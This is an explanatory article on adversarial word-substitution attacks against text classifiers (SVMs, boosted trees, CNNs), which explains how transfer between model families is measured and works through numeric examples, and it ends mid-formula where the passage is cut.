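# Whether adversarial vulnerability transfers between boosted trees, support vector machines and convolutional networks on text

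## Text classifiers and word-level attacks

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, shops use them to sort favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and banks can use them to route complaints to the right department. A learning algorithm usually derives the classifier's rules from texts that people have already labelled. The resulting classifier often labels new texts accurately, but small changes in wording can cause it to assign the wrong label.

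Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, give an example from film reviews. A critic called *One Hour Photo* "an intriguing snapshot of one man and his delusions" and regretted that it had so few flashes of insight. A neural network labelled the sentence correctly, but mislabelled it when the researchers replaced "intriguing" with "interesting", although the critic's opinion of the film plainly had not changed. An adversarial example is an altered text that a classifier mislabels even though its correct label is still the same. A word-level attack is a procedure that produces such texts by replacing words, usually with near-synonyms.

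The network in that example is only one kind of classifier. *Robustness Tests of NLP Machine Learning Models* (Singh, Jindal and colleagues, 2021) reports that support vector machines and boosted trees are popular alongside small neural networks in regulated businesses such as finance. Each of these is a model family, a group of classifiers produced by the same kind of learning algorithm. Would the swap that misled the network also mislead a support vector machine or a set of boosted trees trained on the same reviews? If the families differ, does the difference show how much each depends on a few decisive words, whose removal or replacement alone greatly changes the classifier's score? The answer depends partly on what it means for vulnerability to "transfer" and partly on how each classifier works.

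### From words to numbers

Classifiers compute with numbers, so a developer must first choose a text representation, the numbers that stand in for the text. A common choice is the tf-idf vector, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". It has one entry for every word in the vocabulary, and the entry for word t in text d is

tf-idf(t, d) = tf(t, d) × log(N / n(t))

where tf(t, d) counts how often the word occurs in the text, N is the number of texts in the collection, and n(t) is the number of texts that contain the word. Suppose that "escrow" occurs three times in one complaint and appears in 100 complaints out of 10,000. With natural logarithms its entry is 3 × log(100), or about 13.8. A word that appears in every complaint gets log(1), which is zero, however often the writer repeats it.

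These vectors are long and mostly zeros. In *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) used a vocabulary of 70,631 words for a collection of newsgroup posts, and scaled each vector to length one so that longer posts would not have larger vectors. A tf-idf vector of single words does not record word order, so "the bank charged the customer" and "the customer charged the bank" have identical vectors. Nor does it record similarity of meaning, since "intriguing" and "interesting" have separate entries that are no more closely related than those for "intriguing" and "mortgage". The vector omits any out-of-vocabulary word, meaning one for which the classifier has no entry.

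A word embedding is a list of numbers, often 300, that represents one word. Algorithms such as word2vec and GloVe compute these lists from large amounts of unlabelled text, so that words used in similar ways lie close together. A text then becomes a table with one row per word, in the original order. Embeddings can cover words that never occurred in the labelled texts. In an experiment by Arras and colleagues, one post contained "weightlessness", which was absent from the training posts. Their support vector machine could not use the word, but their neural network could still use it as a sign that the post was about space. Words that have no embedding need a placeholder, such as a row of zeros or random numbers.

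Words that are close together in an embedding are used in similar ways, but they don't always have similar meanings. "Good" and "bad", for example, fit into the same sentences. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) used word2vec embeddings trained on 100 billion words of Google News, in which the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good". After the embeddings were adjusted by training on labelled film reviews, the nearest neighbour became "terrible".

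### The three kinds of classifier

A linear support vector machine (SVM) multiplies each entry of a text's vector by a weight and adds up the results:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the entries, w₁, w₂ and so on the weights, and b a constant. With two labels, the sign of the score decides between them. With more, the classifier computes one score per label and picks the highest. Training looks for weights that put the boundary between the labels as far as possible from the nearest training texts on either side, while tolerating some texts on the wrong side. Joachims, in *Text Categorization with Support Vector Machines*, an early study of the method on text, argued that it suits material in which many words each carry some information, and reported substantial improvements over the best methods then in use.

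A kernel SVM replaces the weighted sum of words with a weighted sum of similarities between the new text and certain training texts, using a formula for similarity called the kernel. A polynomial kernel accounts for combinations of words, so two words together can count for more or less than the sum of their separate effects. A radial basis function (RBF) kernel makes similarity fall off with the distance between two vectors. With either kernel, a word's influence can depend on the other words in the text, unlike in the linear weighted sum.

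Gradient-boosted trees score a text by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree sorts the text through a chain of comparisons, such as whether the tf-idf entry for "mortgage" exceeds some threshold, to a leaf that holds a number. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) describes the widely used software of that name, which adds the trees one at a time during training. It builds each new tree to reduce the error that remains after the earlier ones, subject to a penalty on the number of leaves and the size of the numbers they hold, and it can then scale down the tree's contribution to leave room for later trees. Most words are absent from most texts, so XGBoost also learns a default branch at each comparison for texts in which the entry is missing. A random forest also combines many trees, but it trains them independently and pools their votes.

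Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) for text start from the table of embeddings. In Kim's simple design, a filter is a set of weights that covers a window of a few consecutive words. The network slides the filter along the text and computes at each position i

cᵢ = g(w · xᵢ + b)

where xᵢ holds the embeddings of the words in the window, w the filter's weights, b a constant and g a simple non-linear function. It then keeps only the highest value that each filter reached anywhere in the text, a step known as max pooling, and a final layer turns the retained values into a score for each label. Kim used 100 filters for each of three window sizes: three, four and five words. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, examined what such filters respond to. One filter in their network for reviews of electronic goods gave its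 highest score to "poorly designed junk". They also found that a single filter often picks out several quite different groups of phrases, so the common description of a filter as a detector for one type of phrase is too neat.

SVMs and boosted trees on text usually receive tf-idf vectors, and CNNs usually receive embeddings. Singh and colleagues used these pairings, as did Arras and colleagues for the SVM and the CNN. The pairings make sense because a convolution needs a sequence to slide along, and an SVM or a tree needs the same number of entries for every text, which tf-idf supplies. *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) also found that CNNs seem to classify sentences better with word2vec or GloVe than with vectors that only mark which word is present.

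Giving each classifier a different text representation makes it harder to compare model families. If a synonym misleads the CNN but not the SVM, the cause may be the learning algorithm, or it may be that one classifier received embeddings and the other word counts. Ordinary accuracy does not reveal this problem. On newsgroup posts from twenty topics, the SVM of Arras and colleagues labelled 80.10% correctly and their best CNN 80.19%. An experimenter could separate the two causes by, for example, giving an SVM the average of a text's embeddings. Singh and colleagues list averaged embeddings as a possible representation but did not test them.

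### The three steps of an attack

Word-level attacks share three components. A search step picks the words to replace, a replacement step proposes substitutes for each of them, and a check on meaning removes substitutes that would change what the text says or make it ungrammatical. Singh and colleagues give the example of a product reviewer who finds it difficult to select a station "with good reception". The search picks "good", the replacement step proposes "fantastic", "fine" and "adequate", and the check leaves "fantastic". *TextAttack* (2020), a software framework for building attacks, adds a fourth component, the goal, which for a classifier is usually any wrong label. Because the components are separable, two attacks can share a search step and still differ in strength.

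Substitutes can come from a thesaurus, from the neighbours of a word in an embedding, or from a language model that fills in a blank. According to the survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021), a thesaurus often gives no way to identify which sense of a word the writer meant. Embedding neighbours include opposites such as "fast" and "slow". One remedy is counter-fitting, which adjusts the embedding to pull synonyms together and push merely related words apart. Language models take account of the surrounding words but need more computation.

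The check on meaning may require the substitute to be the same part of speech as the original word, the two words' embeddings to be close enough, or a separate program to rate the two sentences as similar. None of these tests guarantees that the correct label stays the same. If "good" becomes "bad", for example, a classifier that changes its label has made no mistake. Roth and colleagues judged in 2021 that automatic measures of similarity were still not close to human judgement.

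An attack's success rate can depend heavily on how many words the attacker may change and how strictly the replacements are checked. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed one or two replacements, required each to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the original word, and left common function words unchanged. They could flip the CNN's label on only 41 film-review sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) presented TextFooler, an attack that draws substitutes from counter-fitted embeddings and has no such small limit on the number of replacements. It cut the accuracy of a CNN of the same basic design from 78.0% to 2.8% on another set of film-review sentences, while changing about 14% of the words. The two attacks differ in several ways, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of them, but it shows that a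 success rate means little without the rules the attacker followed.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker sees the classifier's parameters: the weights of an SVM, the thresholds and leaf scores of the trees, or the filters of a CNN. A black-box attacker can only submit texts and observe the outputs, and makes up for the missing knowledge with repeated queries. In the setting of Jin and colleagues, the outputs are the predicted label and the classifier's confidence in it. TextFooler sent the CNN an average of 123 queries per film-review sentence (about 20 words) and 3,367 per news article (about 885 words).

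### How an attacker finds the words to change

A search step that suits one model family may work poorly on another, or not at all.

The simplest way to rank words by their influence is the single-word score, which is the score the classifier gives a text containing only that word. For a linear SVM, this is the word's weight times its entry in the vector, plus the constant b. Singh and colleagues call this the weight-based method and used it against their SVM and their boosted trees. They described it as a white-box technique, although an attacker would only need to query the classifier for scores. The method misses effects that depend on combinations of words. TextFooler keeps the context by deleting each word in turn from the full text and ranking the words by how much the score for the correct label falls.

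Gradient search ranks words by how steeply the classifier's error rises when a word's embedding changes slightly. It requires white-box access, but a single backward pass through the network covers every word in the text. *HotFlip* also uses these slopes to estimate the effect of each particular swap. Boosted trees have no useful gradient, because their score changes in jumps and its slope is zero almost everywhere.

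Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards through a network, but it divides up the score itself instead of measuring slopes. It starts with the score for one label, shares it among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats this down to the embeddings. The total stays the same, or nearly the same, at every layer. At the max-pooling step, the window that supplied a filter's highest value receives all of that filter's share. A word's relevance is the sum of the shares within its embedding and may be positive or negative. Arras and colleagues also apply the idea to a linear SVM, where a word's relevance is its weight times its tf-idf entry, plus an equal share of the bias term.

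*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining the predictions of any classifier with only black-box access. LIME makes many copies of a text with random words missing, obtains the classifier's score for each, and fits a weighted sum of words to those scores, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. It then ranks the words by their fitted weights. The weighted sum is a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the classifier near a single text. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on an RBF-kernel SVM that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that one prediction rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. If a weighted sum is a poor approximation of the classifier even close to the text, the surrogate can rank the words wrongly.

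Two other methods use no information about the classifier. One ranks the words of a text by tf-idf, on the assumption that words frequent in this text and rare elsewhere indicate its subject. The other picks words at random and serves as a baseline. If an informed search lowers accuracy no more than random replacement does, it has not found words that the classifier particularly depends on.

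## What it means for vulnerability to transfer

Suppose that an attacker alters film reviews until an SVM mislabels them, and then asks whether a CNN trained on the same reviews has the same weakness. The word "transfer" can cover four different claims about the two classifiers:

- Example transfer: the same altered text fools both. The classifier that the attacker worked against is the source, and the other is the target.
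- Shared vulnerability: the attack succeeds against each classifier when the attacker runs it afresh on each, whether or not the altered texts are the same.
- Shared decisive words: both scores depend heavily on the same words.
- Equal accuracy loss: both classifiers lose about the same amount of accuracy under attack.

### How the claims come apart

Suppose the SVM's score for the review "a moving and intriguing film" depends mainly on "moving" and the CNN's mainly on "intriguing". An attack on the SVM replaces "moving" with "touching", and an attack on the CNN replaces "intriguing" with "interesting". Both attacks succeed, so both classifiers are vulnerable to word substitution, but neither altered review fools the other classifier.

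Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, built a case like this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a linear classifier and a quadratic one, which can also use products of pairs of pixels, to tell 3s from 7s. Small changes designed to fool one classifier also fooled the other more than 60% of the time. They then marked two pixels in the centre of every image, giving them the same sign in 7s and opposite signs in 3s. The linear classifier could not use the mark because neither pixel is informative alone. The product of the two identified the digit perfectly, and the quadratic classifier relied on it. Small changes still fooled each classifier, but they no longer transferred between the two.

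Example transfer can also occur when the classifiers depend on different words, because an altered text often contains several replacements. If the attacker replaces both "moving" and "intriguing", the SVM may fail because of one and the CNN because of the other. Even if both classifiers depend on "intriguing", they may respond differently when "engrossing" replaces it. If "engrossing" is not in the SVM's vocabulary, the SVM loses a word that supported the correct label, while the CNN receives an embedding close to the original and may keep its label.

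Researchers can compare which words matter most to different classifiers without running an attack. Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, listed each classifier's most important words in each text and measured the overlap between two lists as the number of words on both divided by the number on either. For one restaurant review, the top-ten lists of a linear SVM and XGBoost shared six of fourteen different words, including "fresh" and "quick", an overlap of 0.43. The SVM's list shared five words with that of an LSTM, a neural network that reads a text word by word, an overlap of 0.33. Across three classification tasks, the SVM's and XGBoost's lists were more similar to each other than to those of the neural networks, which did not include a CNN. Two classifiers that agreed on a text's label did not always share more of their important words than two that disagreed.

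Equal accuracy loss is the weakest of the four claims. Imagine that both classifiers label 100 reviews correctly and that an attack fitted to each lowers both to 60%. The SVM may fail on reviews 1 to 40 and the CNN on reviews 41 to 80, with no failure in common. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured this kind of overlap when they compared image classifiers with people. Two classifiers with accuracies p and q that err independently will both be right or both be wrong on a share of items equal to

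expected agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

which is 52% here. The SVM and the CNN actually agree on only the last 20 reviews. The researchers then correct for chance with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means chance-level agreement. The example gives (0.20 − 0.52) / 0.48, or −0.67, so the two classifiers fail on the same reviews much less often than they would by chance.

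One drawback of using kappa to compare classifiers under attack is that it cannot be high when their accuracies differ substantially, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out. If one classifier's accuracy falls to 90% and the other's to 50%, kappa cannot exceed 0.2, even when every review that fools the more accurate classifier also fools the other.

### The transfer rate

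The usual measure of example transfer is the transfer rate:

transfer rate from A to B = (altered texts that fool both A and B) / (altered texts that fool A)

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) calls this ratio the fooling rate and describes it as the most popular measure. Tramèr and colleagues restrict both counts to inputs that A and B each labelled correctly before the attack, and the rest of this section does the same. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) states the same definition as a conditional probability and explains that dividing by all inputs, instead of by those that fooled A, would make the ratio also depend on the accuracy of the two classifiers and the strength of the attack on A.

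Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, define transferability differently. For inputs x and altered versions x′ made to fool A, they count

Ω(A, B) = the number of inputs for which B(x) ≠ B(x′)

This formula counts any change in the prediction of the target, B, whether or not A misclassifies x′. It therefore includes inputs that B labelled wrongly at first and correctly after the alteration. The reported results for digits instead give the share of altered images that B misclassifies. That share excludes these corrections but includes images that B would have misclassified without the alteration.

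### One experiment, several conclusions

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 film reviews to fool an SVM and tries them on a CNN, then does the same from the CNN to the SVM. The attacker does not alter any review that the source model already mislabels.

| | SVM to CNN | CNN to SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that both label correctly at first | 800 | 800 |
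| Altered versions of these that fool the source | 600 | 300 |
| Altered versions that fool both source and target | 150 | 120 |
| Changes in the target's label, over all 1,000 reviews | 180 | 255 |
| Target's errors after equally many random word changes | 30 of 600 | 90 of 300 |
| Transfer rate between two copies of the target | 35% | 80% |

The transfer rate is 25% (150/600) from the SVM to the CNN and 40% (120/300) from the CNN to the SVM, so by this measure attacks transfer better to the SVM. Dividing by all 800 reviews gives 19% and 15%, which reverses the order only because the attack fooled the SVM twice as often as it fooled the CNN. Counting changed predictions reverses the order again, with 180 from the SVM to the CNN and 255 from the CNN to the SVM. The 180 consist of 150 reviews that fooled both classifiers, 20 that fooled only the CNN, and 10 that the CNN mislabelled before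 the attack and labelled correctly after it.

Errors that the target makes without any attack can inflate the transfer rate. Suppose the SVM correctly labels another 100 reviews that the CNN mislabels before the attack. The attack fools the SVM on 70 of these, and the CNN still mislabels 63 of the 70. Including them would raise the transfer rate to 213/670, or 32%, although the attack caused none of the CNN's additional errors. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, a study of image classifiers, by testing only on inputs that every system in the comparison handles correctly.

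A fair test also needs a random-change control. The experimenter takes the same reviews and replaces the same number of words, chosen at random, using the same source of substitutes and the same checks on meaning. In the invented experiment, these changes fool the CNN on 5% of the reviews and the SVM on 30%. Subtracting those figures leaves 20 percentage points for transfer to the CNN and 10 for the SVM. Much of the apparent transfer to the SVM was therefore sensitivity to altered wording in general, rather than to the particular words that the attack on the CNN selected. Tramèr and colleagues found that images of digits had to be moved further in a random direction than in an adversarial one before their label changed, so the control should usually fool a model much less often than a real attack does.

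The number of edits must also be equal. If the attack changes two words per review to fool the SVM but six to fool the CNN, the second set of reviews will lower almost any classifier's accuracy more. Wang and colleagues warn of the same problem with images, where large changes can lower the accuracy of many models that share no weakness. They therefore favour small changes, capped at a quarter of the usual size. Papernot and colleagues matched the average size of their changes to digits across most model families, but could not do so for the decision tree, where the changes were about a tenth as large.

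An attack's stopping rule also affects whether its inputs transfer. An attack that stops at the first wrong label leaves the text just across the source model's boundary, so a target with a slightly different boundary may still label it correctly. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) instead uses the full allowance of changes to make the source as confident as possible in its mistake, because such inputs transfer better.

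Replacements that change the meaning can produce false transfer, because the new label may be correct for both classifiers. In *DecisionRobust* (2026), versions of about 50 film-review sentences altered to fool one model also fooled five others at rates of 65% to 78%. An attempt counted as a success if any of several versions worked. The rates fell to between 17% and 39% when the altered versions also had to pass checks on the label.

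### Subtracting a base rate

Some classifiers are easier to fool than others, whichever model the texts were altered to fool, so a high transfer rate may reflect the target's general weakness more than its similarity to the source. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, correct for this by measuring a base rate for each target. They train two copies of the same network from different random starting values, alter texts to fool one copy, and record how many also fool the other. They then subtract this base rate from the transfer rates obtained with other sources.

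In their illustration, 70% of the texts made against model C fool model A, and 50% fool model B. The base rate, which is the success rate of texts made against a near-identical copy of the target, is 90% for A and 60% for B. C's texts fall 20 points short of the base rate for A and 10 points short for B, so transfer to B is stronger relative to the base rate, even though the texts fool A more often. The same subtraction in the invented experiment gives 25 − 35 = −10 for transfer to the CNN and 40 − 80 = −40 for transfer to the SVM.

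Their procedure needs an adjustment to cover all three model families. A standard linear SVM has a single best solution, so training it twice on the same texts should produce nearly the same classifier and a base rate near 100%. Boosted trees also come out the same each time unless training uses random sampling. To get comparable base rates, an experimenter could train the two copies on different samples of the texts, as the table above assumes.

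Wang and colleagues divide the target's error rate on the altered inputs by its error rate under an attack made directly against it, instead of subtracting the base rate. In the invented experiment, the CNN mislabels 170 of the 800 altered reviews, or 21%, against 37.5% under direct attack, a ratio of 0.57. The SVM mislabels 250, or 31%, against 75% under direct attack, a ratio of 0.42. The two corrections agree here, but they can disagree because only the base rate depends on how much two copies of a classifier differ.

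An attacker who wants to know how often an altered review will also fool another model needs the plain transfer rate, here 25% and 40%. The corrected figures are better evidence of whether two model families have the same weakness, and they lead to the opposite conclusion from the plain rates.

### Why transfer can run better in one direction

Transfer is often asymmetric. For example, Yuan and colleagues found that 35% of the news texts altered to fool BERT-type networks, which are pretrained on large amounts of text, also fooled CNNs, while only 17% transferred in the opposite direction.

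Demontis and colleagues explain how such differences arise for classifiers that have gradients. When an attacker makes a small change of size ε in the direction that most increases the source's error, the target's error rises by approximately

increase ≈ ε × (steepness of the target's error) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the directions in which the two classifiers' errors rise fastest. The angle is the same whichever classifier is the source, but the steepness belongs to the target alone. If cos θ is 0.5 and the steepness is 4 for one classifier and 1 for the other, the same size of change adds 2ε to the error of the steep classifier and only 0.5ε to that of the flat one. Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, attribute asymmetry between two networks of the same design to differences in steepness of this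 kind.

The formula applies only loosely to words, because replacing a word is a discrete change that may be too large for the approximation. Boosted trees also have no useful gradient. Demontis and colleagues caution against comparing steepness across learning algorithms, because the classifier with the steepest error in their digit experiments was not the most vulnerable.

Transfer also depends on the source, the classifier the attack was made against. An attack on an irregular classifier may exploit quirks that would disappear if the classifier were trained on another sample, such as an accidental association between a rare word and a label. With digits and Android apps, Demontis and colleagues found that simpler, more strongly constrained versions of a classifier were generally better sources than complex versions from the same learning algorithm. In *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability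 of Adversarial Directions*, Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) proved that adversarial directions for certain two-layer neural networks transfer to linear classifiers, while the reverse need not hold. They suggested that changes made against more complex models are more likely to transfer. The two results are compatible, though they seem opposed, because the proof concerns which directions exist for different kinds of classifier, while the experiments tested how well an attack finds transferable changes on simpler and more complex versions of the same kind. Neither result shows which of the three families would be the best source on text.

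*The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains* (2023) gives each model two scores, one for how well inputs altered to fool it also fool other models, and one for how well inputs altered to fool other models also fool it. Among boosted trees, SVMs and CNNs, transfer can run in six directions, two for each pair, and an experimenter has to measure each one separately.

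## How one word change affects each kind of classifier

Three small classifiers each score an invented complaint, "My lender added a fee to my mortgage, and the bank will not refund it." A positive score means "loan". An attacker replaces "mortgage" with "hypothec", the Quebec legal term for much the same thing, so the correct label is still "loan". If "hypothec" never occurred in the training complaints, the SVM and the boosted trees have no entry for it, but the convolutional network can still have an embedding for it.

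### Three scores for the same complaint

The linear SVM uses four words, with an entry of 1 for each word that is present and 0 for each that is absent. Its score is

s = 1.2 × mortgage + 0.5 × lender − 0.3 × fee − 0.2 × bank − 0.4

which comes to 0.8 for the original complaint. The edit sets the entry for "mortgage" to 0 and adds nothing in its place. The score falls by 1.2 to −0.4, and the label changes.

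The boosted classifier adds the outputs of two trees, each with one comparison. One tree contributes 0.6 if "mortgage" is present and −0.4 if it is absent. The other contributes 0.5 if "lender" is present and −0.3 if it is absent. The sum is 1.1 before the edit and 0.1 after it, so the label is still "loan". Gradient boosting turns such a sum s into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), as *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) explains. Here the probability of "loan" falls from 75% to 52%, so an attacker who can see it knows that the edit helped. Also replacing "lender" with another out-of-vocabulary word, such as "financier", lowers the sum to −0.7 and changes the label.

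The network has one filter, which covers a single word at a time, and its score is twice the filter's largest response minus 1.5. The filter's response is 0.9 to "mortgage", 0.7 to "lender" and lower to every other word, so the score is 0.3. If "hypothec" replaces "mortgage" and has a similar embedding that produces a response of 0.8, the score falls to 0.1 and the label stays the same. If its embedding is further away and the response is only 0.2, the largest response is the one to "lender", so the score falls to 2 × 0.7 − 1.5, or −0.1, and the label changes.

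| Edit | Linear SVM | Two trees | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| "mortgage" replaced, response 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "mortgage" replaced, response 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| "lender" replaced | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Both replaced, responses at most 0.8 and "hypothec" at 0.8 | −0.9 | −0.7 | 0.1 |

Changing one word is enough to fool the SVM but not the trees. Fooling the trees takes both word changes, which also fool the SVM. Deleting "mortgage" would fool the SVM and the network but not the trees, as does the replacement whose filter response is 0.2. Other weights would put the three classifiers in a different order of fragility, so the example is not evidence of which family is most robust. The edit subtracts a weight from the SVM's score, switches a branch in the trees and substitutes one filter response for another in the network.

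### Weights and distances in SVMs

The linear SVM's weighted sum is a dot product, and its gradient is simply the vector of weights, as Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, point out, and so it is the same for every text. If the entries for other words stay fixed, replacing word a with word b changes the score by

change = w_b x_b − w_a x_a

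whatever else the text contains. The effects of several replacements add up. An attacker who knows the weights can list the words in order of weight times entry and remove them from the top until the score crosses zero.

How many words that takes depends partly on how training distributes the weights. An L1 penalty, on the sum of the weights' absolute values, sets many of them to exactly zero. An L2 penalty, on the sum of their squares, tends to spread weight over more entries. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, compared the two penalties on linear classifiers distinguishing handwritten 2s from 6s. Both classifiers made errors on 1.5% of test images, but the L1 version was significantly easier to fool because its large weights were on a few pixels. The test used logistic regression and images, but the same arithmetic applies to a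 linear SVM whose weight is concentrated on a few words. The SVM that Singh and colleagues trained on consumer complaints had an L2 penalty.

Length normalisation complicates the subtraction. The *Feature extraction* documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, describes a default setting that divides every tf-idf vector by its length. Removing one word therefore increases the entries for all the others. In the documentation's example, one text contains one term three times and a second term once, and their normalised entries are 0.819 and 0.573. Another text contains only the first term, also three times, and its entry is 1. Deleting the second term from the first text would therefore raise the first term's entry from 0.819 to 1, an increase of 22%.

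In general, if word k has entry xₖ in a vector of length one, deleting it multiplies every other entry by 1 / √(1 − xₖ²), and a linear score s with constant b becomes

s′ = (s − b − wₖxₖ) / √(1 − xₖ²) + b

Suppose that the SVM in the example normalises its vectors. Each of the four entries is then 0.5 and the score is 0.2. Replacing "bank" with an out-of-vocabulary word raises the score to 0.41. About half of the increase comes from losing the negative weight of "bank", and the other half from the larger entries for "mortgage", "lender" and "fee". These entries grow substantially because the text has only four words that count. Removing a word with an entry of 0.1, which is more typical of a long complaint, would multiply the remaining entries by only 1.005.

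A kernel SVM has no fixed weight for a word. With the RBF kernel its score is

s(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

where the xᵢ are the support vectors, the training texts that remain in the formula after training. Each yᵢ is +1 or −1 according to the text's label, αᵢ is its importance, and γ controls how fast similarity fades with distance. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (2017) gives the kernel's width as √(2/γ), so a larger γ confines each support vector's influence to texts that closely resemble it.

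For vectors of zeros and ones, the squared distance is the number of words that occur in one text but not the other. Suppose γ is 0.5, b is 0.1, and there are only two support vectors, equally weighted: a loan complaint with "mortgage", "lender" and "fee", and a non-loan complaint with "fee" and "bank". The original complaint differs from the loan text by one word and from the other by two, so its score is e^(−0.5) − e^(−1) + 0.1, or 0.34. Deleting "mortgage" swaps the distances, which lowers the score to −0.14 and changes the label. If the complaint had six more words that neither support vector contains, the same deletion would lower the score only from 0.11 to 0.09, and the label would stay the same. In a linear SVM with unnormalised entries, the six extra words would not alter the effect of deleting "mortgage".

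Normalisation limits how far such padding can move a text. If both vectors have length one, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2(x · xᵢ), which cannot exceed 2 because tf-idf entries are never negative.

Whether an altered text fools a second classifier also depends on how far it is from the training texts. Biggio and colleagues, who studied malicious PDF files, warn that an attack may push an input into a region with hardly any training examples, where training has done little to constrain the score. An attacker who fools a substitute classifier there has only weak evidence that the real one will fail too. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term to the attack that favours inputs resembling known examples of the desired label. For text, this is a reason to avoid rare and awkward replacement words.

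### Thresholds, depth and many trees

Boosted trees respond to an edit only if it moves an entry across a threshold. Kantchelian and colleagues note that all values between two neighbouring thresholds lead to the same prediction, and that software usually sets the threshold at 0.5 for entries that can only be 0 or 1. Lowering a tf-idf entry from 0.30 to 0.20 changes nothing if the only threshold for that word is 0.05, but removing the word may change the output a great deal. With length normalisation, editing one word can also lift the entry of an untouched word over a threshold.

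The effect of deleting a word depends on how the software stores absent words. XGBoost's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that its trees treat the empty entries of a sparse matrix as missing values, so a text that lacks the word takes the default branch. If a developer converts the matrix to a dense one, the empty entries can become zeros, which the trees compare with the threshold like any other number, so the same text can reach a different leaf. The default branch can also be the one that high values take, in which case deleting a frequent word makes no difference at that comparison.

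In a deeper tree, the effect of one word can depend on others. Suppose a single tree replaces the two in the example. It gives 0.6 if "mortgage" is present. If "mortgage" is absent, it checks for "lender" and gives 0.3 if that word is present and −0.5 if not. Removing "lender" from the original complaint has no effect, because the tree doesn't check for it when "mortgage" is present. Once "mortgage" is gone, removing "lender" lowers the score by 0.8. An attack that ranks all the words once, by deleting each from the original text, would rank "lender" last and could miss the effect of removing both words.

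A real boosted classifier adds up the outputs of many such trees, and a label changes only when the combined change in those outputs exceeds the classifier's margin. Singh and colleagues limited their trees to a depth of six, so a text passes through at most six comparisons in each tree. An edit to one word affects only the trees that test that word on the path the text takes. Demontis and colleagues found that random forests withstood attacks on Android apps, which changed only a few entries, much better than attacks on digits, and they give a similar reason.

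A classifier with many trees can still depend on only a few words. Shrinkage scales down each new tree, which limits how much one tree contributes but not how many trees test the same word. Suppose that boosting with squared error has to close a gap of 1.0 in the score of mortgage complaints and keeps 30% of each tree's correction, the rate that Singh and colleagues used. If three trees in a row test "mortgage", they add 0.30, 0.21 and 0.147 to the score, for a total of 0.657. Replacing that one word undoes all three additions.

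Column subsampling gives each tree a random part of the vocabulary, which can force some trees to use different words. Chen and Guestrin recommend it to reduce overfitting, in which a model learns accidental patterns in the training data. Singh and colleagues gave every tree the full vocabulary, so that setting did not prevent the trees from reusing the same few words.

### Filters and max pooling

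In a CNN, the response of a filter to a phrase is a sum of one contribution per word. Jacovi and colleagues write it as

response = w₁ · f₁ + w₂ · f₂ + … + wₗ · fₗ

where wᵢ is the embedding of the word at position i in the window and fᵢ is the part of the filter that applies to that position. One filter in their network for reviews of electronic goods had a response of 6.42 to "still working perfect", of which "perfect" supplied 3.62. For "still working great" the response was 5.45. Exchanging one word of praise for another thus cost 15% of the response, where a tf-idf classifier would have lost its entry for "perfect" completely.

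Some words contribute a negative amount. Another filter in that network had a response of 9.50 to "is extremely useful" but 3.44 to "is only useful", because "only" contributed −2.82 where "extremely" had contributed 3.24. This shows that an attacker can suppress the response to "useful" by editing the word beside it, although this edit is not an adversarial example because it changes the meaning. In a linear SVM with one entry per word, the same edit would leave the contribution of "useful" unchanged, apart from any rescaling.

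A word in the middle of a text lies in one window of width one, two of width two and three of width three. The CNN of Singh and colleagues used all three widths, so replacing such a word altered six windows for every set of filters. Deleting a word, unlike replacing it with a placeholder, also brings the words on either side together and creates new phrases.

Max pooling then discards most of these changes. If m is a filter's highest response to the original text, r the highest response among windows that do not contain the edited word, and m′ the highest among the edited windows, the retained value falls by

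fall = m − max(m′, r)

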